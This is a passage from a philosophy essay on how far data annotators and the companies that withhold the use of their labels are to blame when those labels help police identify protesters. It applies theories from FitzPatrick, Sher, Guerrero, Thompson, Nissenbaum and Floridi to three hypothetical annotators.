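Most philosophers think that Rosen and Zimmerman excuse too many people. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, argues that blame does not have to trace back to a wrong done knowingly. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sincerely thinks that his harsh dealings are acceptable. Potter dismissed everyone who disagreed with him, but he may never have refused to examine his views while knowing that he should.

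FitzPatrick asks what Potter could reasonably have been expected to do about his ignorance. Potter was educated, lived in the same town as people who challenged him, and would never have relied on one biased source for advice about the stock market. Only faults such as arrogance and laziness kept him from thinking as carefully about how he treated people as he did about his investments. FitzPatrick therefore considers him blameworthy.

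By the same test, Ben could reasonably have been expected to send one message. If he did not send it because he was incurious, he is to blame even if he never thought of it as a duty. If he was afraid that the platform would drop workers who asked questions, the case against him is weaker.

Neil Levy, who shares much of Rosen's view, objects that people can act only on reasons they can see. Potter does not regard his arrogance as a fault, so he sees no reason to correct it. But on this view, the most complacent people would have the best excuse.

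George Sher would blame some people who have no such faults. In his example, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car for what should be a few minutes, gets caught up in a crisis at her children's school and forgets the dog, which she later finds unconscious. Many people would blame her, even though she meant no harm and had done nothing wrong earlier. Sher thinks she can be to blame simply because she should and could have remembered. On this view, Ben may be to blame even if he failed to think about the placards only because he was worrying about a sick child.

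Alexander Guerrero's argument gives more reason to blame Ana. She tried to find out the use, so her ignorance is not her fault, but she knows that she is ignorant. Guerrero thinks people can be to blame for doing something they realise may well be wrong, even if they could not have settled the doubt. Applied too broadly, this would rule out most annotation, because almost any label could help someone do harm. It makes more sense when a worker has a specific reason for suspicion, as Krystal Kauffman did when she began to get tasks about border crossings.

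Applied to the three annotators, the views come out roughly like this:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen and Zimmerman | Not to blame | To blame only if he knew he ought to ask | Not to blame |
| FitzPatrick | Not to blame | To blame if a fault such as laziness kept him from asking | Not to blame |
| Sher | Not to blame | To blame if he should and could have realised | Not to blame, unless she should have seen through the lie |
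| Guerrero | To blame if she suspected a serious wrong and carried on | To blame if he suspected a serious wrong and carried on | Not to blame, unless she still had serious doubts |

Some annotators know the use and see nothing wrong with it. Rosen would excuse them if their moral mistake is not their fault. Others, including Harman in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate* (2011), would still blame them, because they judge people by how much concern they show for others, and someone who knowingly helps to jail protesters shows little. But most philosophers who take this approach agree that people must know the facts before their actions can reveal a lack of concern, so they would have no more reason than Rosen to blame Ana or Carla.

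### The problem of many hands

Thousands of people may have contributed to the arrests, including other annotators, engineers, managers and police officers. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

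Thompson would ask separately of each person whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted from ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects two common alternatives, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. His later essay *Designing Responsibility* (2017) adds that ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent.

Annotators can often truthfully say, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson points out that if this excuses one person, it also excuses the replacement, and so on until nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the result had nothing else been enough to produce it. Suppose the client needs three matching outlines of each face and gets five. Removing any one would change nothing, but it would be odd to conclude that none of the five annotators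 helped.

Helping to cause a harm does not make someone responsible for all of it. Thompson recommends describing outcomes narrowly. We may be unable to name anyone who caused all the damage from an oil spill, but able to name the person who skipped a safety precaution. Likewise, Ben did not jail anyone, and he can be blamed at most for outlining faces at demonstrations without asking why.

Thompson thinks that the harm may be far greater than all the individual faults combined, even after everyone has received their share of the blame. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, warn against concluding too quickly that no individual is responsible. Elsewhere, they distinguish two situations that the phrase "many hands" can describe. In a responsibility void, nobody is responsible for the outcome. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible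 for different features of the outcome. Responsibility in the protest case looks fragmented. The police are responsible for the arrests, the company for its lie to Carla, and Ben perhaps for not asking.

Leaving individuals out altogether also makes it harder to prevent the next failure. Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for choosing not to blame individuals. The commission wrote of a "failure of imagination" and of information that "was not shared". Readers could not tell who should have shared it, so they could not tell which jobs needed to change.

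### Responsibility in computing

Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, extended the problem of many hands to computer systems. She worried that accountability was eroding as people handed important tasks over to computers, and she identified many hands as one of four barriers to it. The others were developers dismissing errors as unavoidable bugs, people blaming the computer itself, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) apply that analysis to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*.

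The way engineers divide up their work adds to the difficulty. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects. Guidelines on responsible AI call for engineers to consider how their systems might do harm, but the interviewees often thought such questions were beyond their power, abilities or responsibility.

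Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of building software from components that people can use without knowing how they work inside. They explain in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that modularity lets people build large systems that nobody fully understands. It also makes it harder for an engineer to know whether the data was biased or what customers will do with the product, and so harder to feel responsible for either.

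Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common this attitude is, and an engineer who feels no responsibility may still have some. Some of these engineers may be unable to find out how others use their components. But an engineer who could ask a colleague or read a customer's contract, and instead treats the matter as somebody else's concern, is closer to Ben than to Ana. Many engineers can also ask with less risk to their income than an annotator can.

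### Responsibility without fault

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) considers harms caused by actions that are each morally neutral. Outlining a face is harmless, and so is writing a program that compares outlines, but together they can help police jail a protester. If we judge only people's intentions, we may find nobody to hold responsible, because neither the annotator nor the programmer intended that.

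Floridi proposes to begin with the harm and work backwards. He borrows the idea from backpropagation, a method of training neural networks that traces an error in the output back through the network and adjusts the connections that produced it. His version has five steps:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Find the people, and any machines, whose actions together caused it.
3. Treat each of them as fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. Anyone who can show that they were not involved is exempt.
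4. Correct the outcome, using laws, codes of conduct and incentives to change what they do.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

The third step resembles strict liability, a legal rule under which, for example, the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for damage from the plant even if the operator was not at fault.

Two Dutch court cases show how this might work. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the country's Supreme Court held all three riders in such a row fully responsible, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. A similar rule let up to three boats moor side by side on a river. When a fourth joined them, the court decided in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to move.

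Floridi suggests that responsibility could also vary with people's ability to avoid the harm. By this measure, Ana has very little responsibility. If she quits, the platform can replace her, while the client could end the project with one decision.

His proposal also depends on what he calls common knowledge. Everyone must know that they will all be responsible, know that the others know it, and so on. Cyclists who know the rule watch out for a third rider. Annotators cannot restrain themselves or each other if they have no idea what outcome they are contributing to. The proposal therefore gives companies a reason to tell annotators how their judgments will be used, and is a poor ground for holding annotators responsible when companies have not told them.

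The main objection is that responsibility without fault loses its connection with blame. Blaming people normally means saying they should have done better, and Ana did what anyone could have asked of her. Calling her fully responsible is unfair if it means she deserves resentment or punishment, and otherwise it doesn't use "responsible" in its usual sense.

Floridi accepts that the complaint of unfairness is reasonable, but he replies that in some tragic situations people are responsible for things they could not have prevented. In other cases, he thinks that common knowledge at least partly makes up for the lack of intention, and that the aim is to prevent harm rather than to punish.

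This reply makes his proposal more plausible as a way of preventing harm, but he mostly concedes the point about blame. A fine can keep cyclists from riding three abreast without anyone thinking them wicked. Strict liability also suits the operator of a nuclear plant, who chose a dangerous business, profits from it and can buy insurance. An annotator who earns a dollar an hour can hardly insure against what a client may do. Floridi himself notes that a successful executive is in a better position to challenge an immoral policy than a young employee, and that holding people fully responsible might scare them away from useful work.

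### Blame, answering and asking

People who argue about whether an annotator is responsible may mean any of these:

- Being to blame means deserving resentment, punishment or guilt for what one did.
- Having to answer for an outcome means owing others an account of one's part in it, and sometimes help in repairing the damage.
- Having a duty to ask means being obliged to find out more before acting.

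The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that different kinds of responsibility may require different kinds of knowledge. A careful driver who hits a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van is not to blame, but should still stop, help and explain what happened. Rosen thinks that such a driver may feel miserable, and perhaps should, because the driver's own actions caused the injury. He calls this feeling agent-regret, a term he takes from Bernard Williams, and distinguishes it from guilt. Many annotators may feel it when they learn years later that a client was military. Others have no reason to blame them, even though they have reason to regret what happened.

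Carla is in the same position as the driver. If a journalist or a court investigates the arrests, she should say what she labelled and what the company told her, and she can do so without admitting fault. Companies should have to answer for far more, since they hold the contracts and the records, but they may still struggle to trace a particular harm. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues find in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack practices that help other industries identify and correct failures.

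The duty to ask depends on how serious the harm could be, whether there are warning signs, and how difficult or risky it is to ask. Ben had a clear warning and a free help desk, so he should have asked. An annotator with the same photographs would have a weaker duty on a platform that blocks people who complain. The duty also requires that asking could get an answer. The former Appen manager who felt "part of a war somewhere" asked about the project and learned nothing.

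### Those who withhold the use

Whoever withholds the use from an annotator may seem to take on the responsibility that the annotator cannot bear. The company that lied to Carla knew about the police and freely chose to hide their involvement, so it meets both the control and knowledge conditions, while Carla does not meet the knowledge condition.

But one person is not more to blame just because another is less so. If the company had told Carla the truth and she had carried on, she would have been to blame, and the company would have been no less to blame for supplying the police. By lying, the company committed a further wrong, because it got her to do something she might have refused to do.

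The claim is more convincing if it says that a duty, rather than blame, passes to the company. Annotators who know how their judgments will be used can notice that the use is harmful and object or refuse to take part. A company that withholds the use removes that check, so it should make sure someone else checks for harm. This duty applies even when the company has a good reason to withhold information. For example, a company does nothing wrong by hiding from red-teamers which developer built a model, to keep their ratings fair. But if the developer intends to ignore serious faults, the red-teamers cannot take that into account, so the company must.

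This can fail when the person who seems to be withholding the use does not know it either. A platform may know only the vendor, and the vendor only a project's code name. Each can truthfully say that it hid nothing, and the result may be the kind of responsibility void that Braham and van Hees describe. Thompson's remedy is to make particular people responsible for the organisation's design, with enough independence to resist pressure and enough information to foresee problems. For annotation, that could mean letting a company keep a use from its workers only if a named person knows the use, has the power to stop the project, and will answer for it.

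A company is still responsible for a use if it deliberately avoided finding out about it. Thomas Aquinas called choosing not to know something in order to have an excuse "affected ignorance", and even Rosen would generally blame people for it. Many participants in the experiments on wilful ignorance did something similar when they chose not to click the button. Thompson argues that executives are also responsible if they should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were likely, even if they could not have predicted the particular mistake. A company that sells outlines of faces to anyone who pays may not know that a certain police force will buy them, but it should expect customers of that kind.

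### When telling people shifts the blame

A company could also use disclosure to protect itself. Suppose the platform adds the line "Labels may support law enforcement and other lawful purposes" to the screen where workers accept a task. Ana clicks "accept" because she needs the money. When the story of the arrests comes out, the company says that its annotators knew and agreed. Ana has the least power of anyone involved, and she has lost her best excuse, which was that she didn't know. She is in much the same position as the operators Elish describes, who took the blame for machines they barely controlled.

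The line on the screen shows less about Ana's responsibility than the company suggests. It tells her too little, since "law enforcement" could mean finding lost children. It also bears only on the knowledge condition, not on control. Discussing Aristotle's example of a captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, Thompson argues that having only bad options does not remove all responsibility, but that we have to judge people by the options they had. If refusing the task would have meant that Ana could not pay her rent, she is much less to blame than someone who could easily have taken other work. Since blame is not a fixed quantity, nothing Ana learned makes the company less responsible for choosing the client.

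Keeping Ana ignorant for her own protection would be a strange solution, because it would preserve her excuse by preventing her from acting on her conscience. The company could instead describe the use specifically enough for her to judge it, let her refuse without losing access to other tasks, and put in writing that accepting the work does not make her answerable for the company's choice of client. If it tells her about the police but won't let her refuse safely, she has good reason to suspect that the notice is meant to protect the company.
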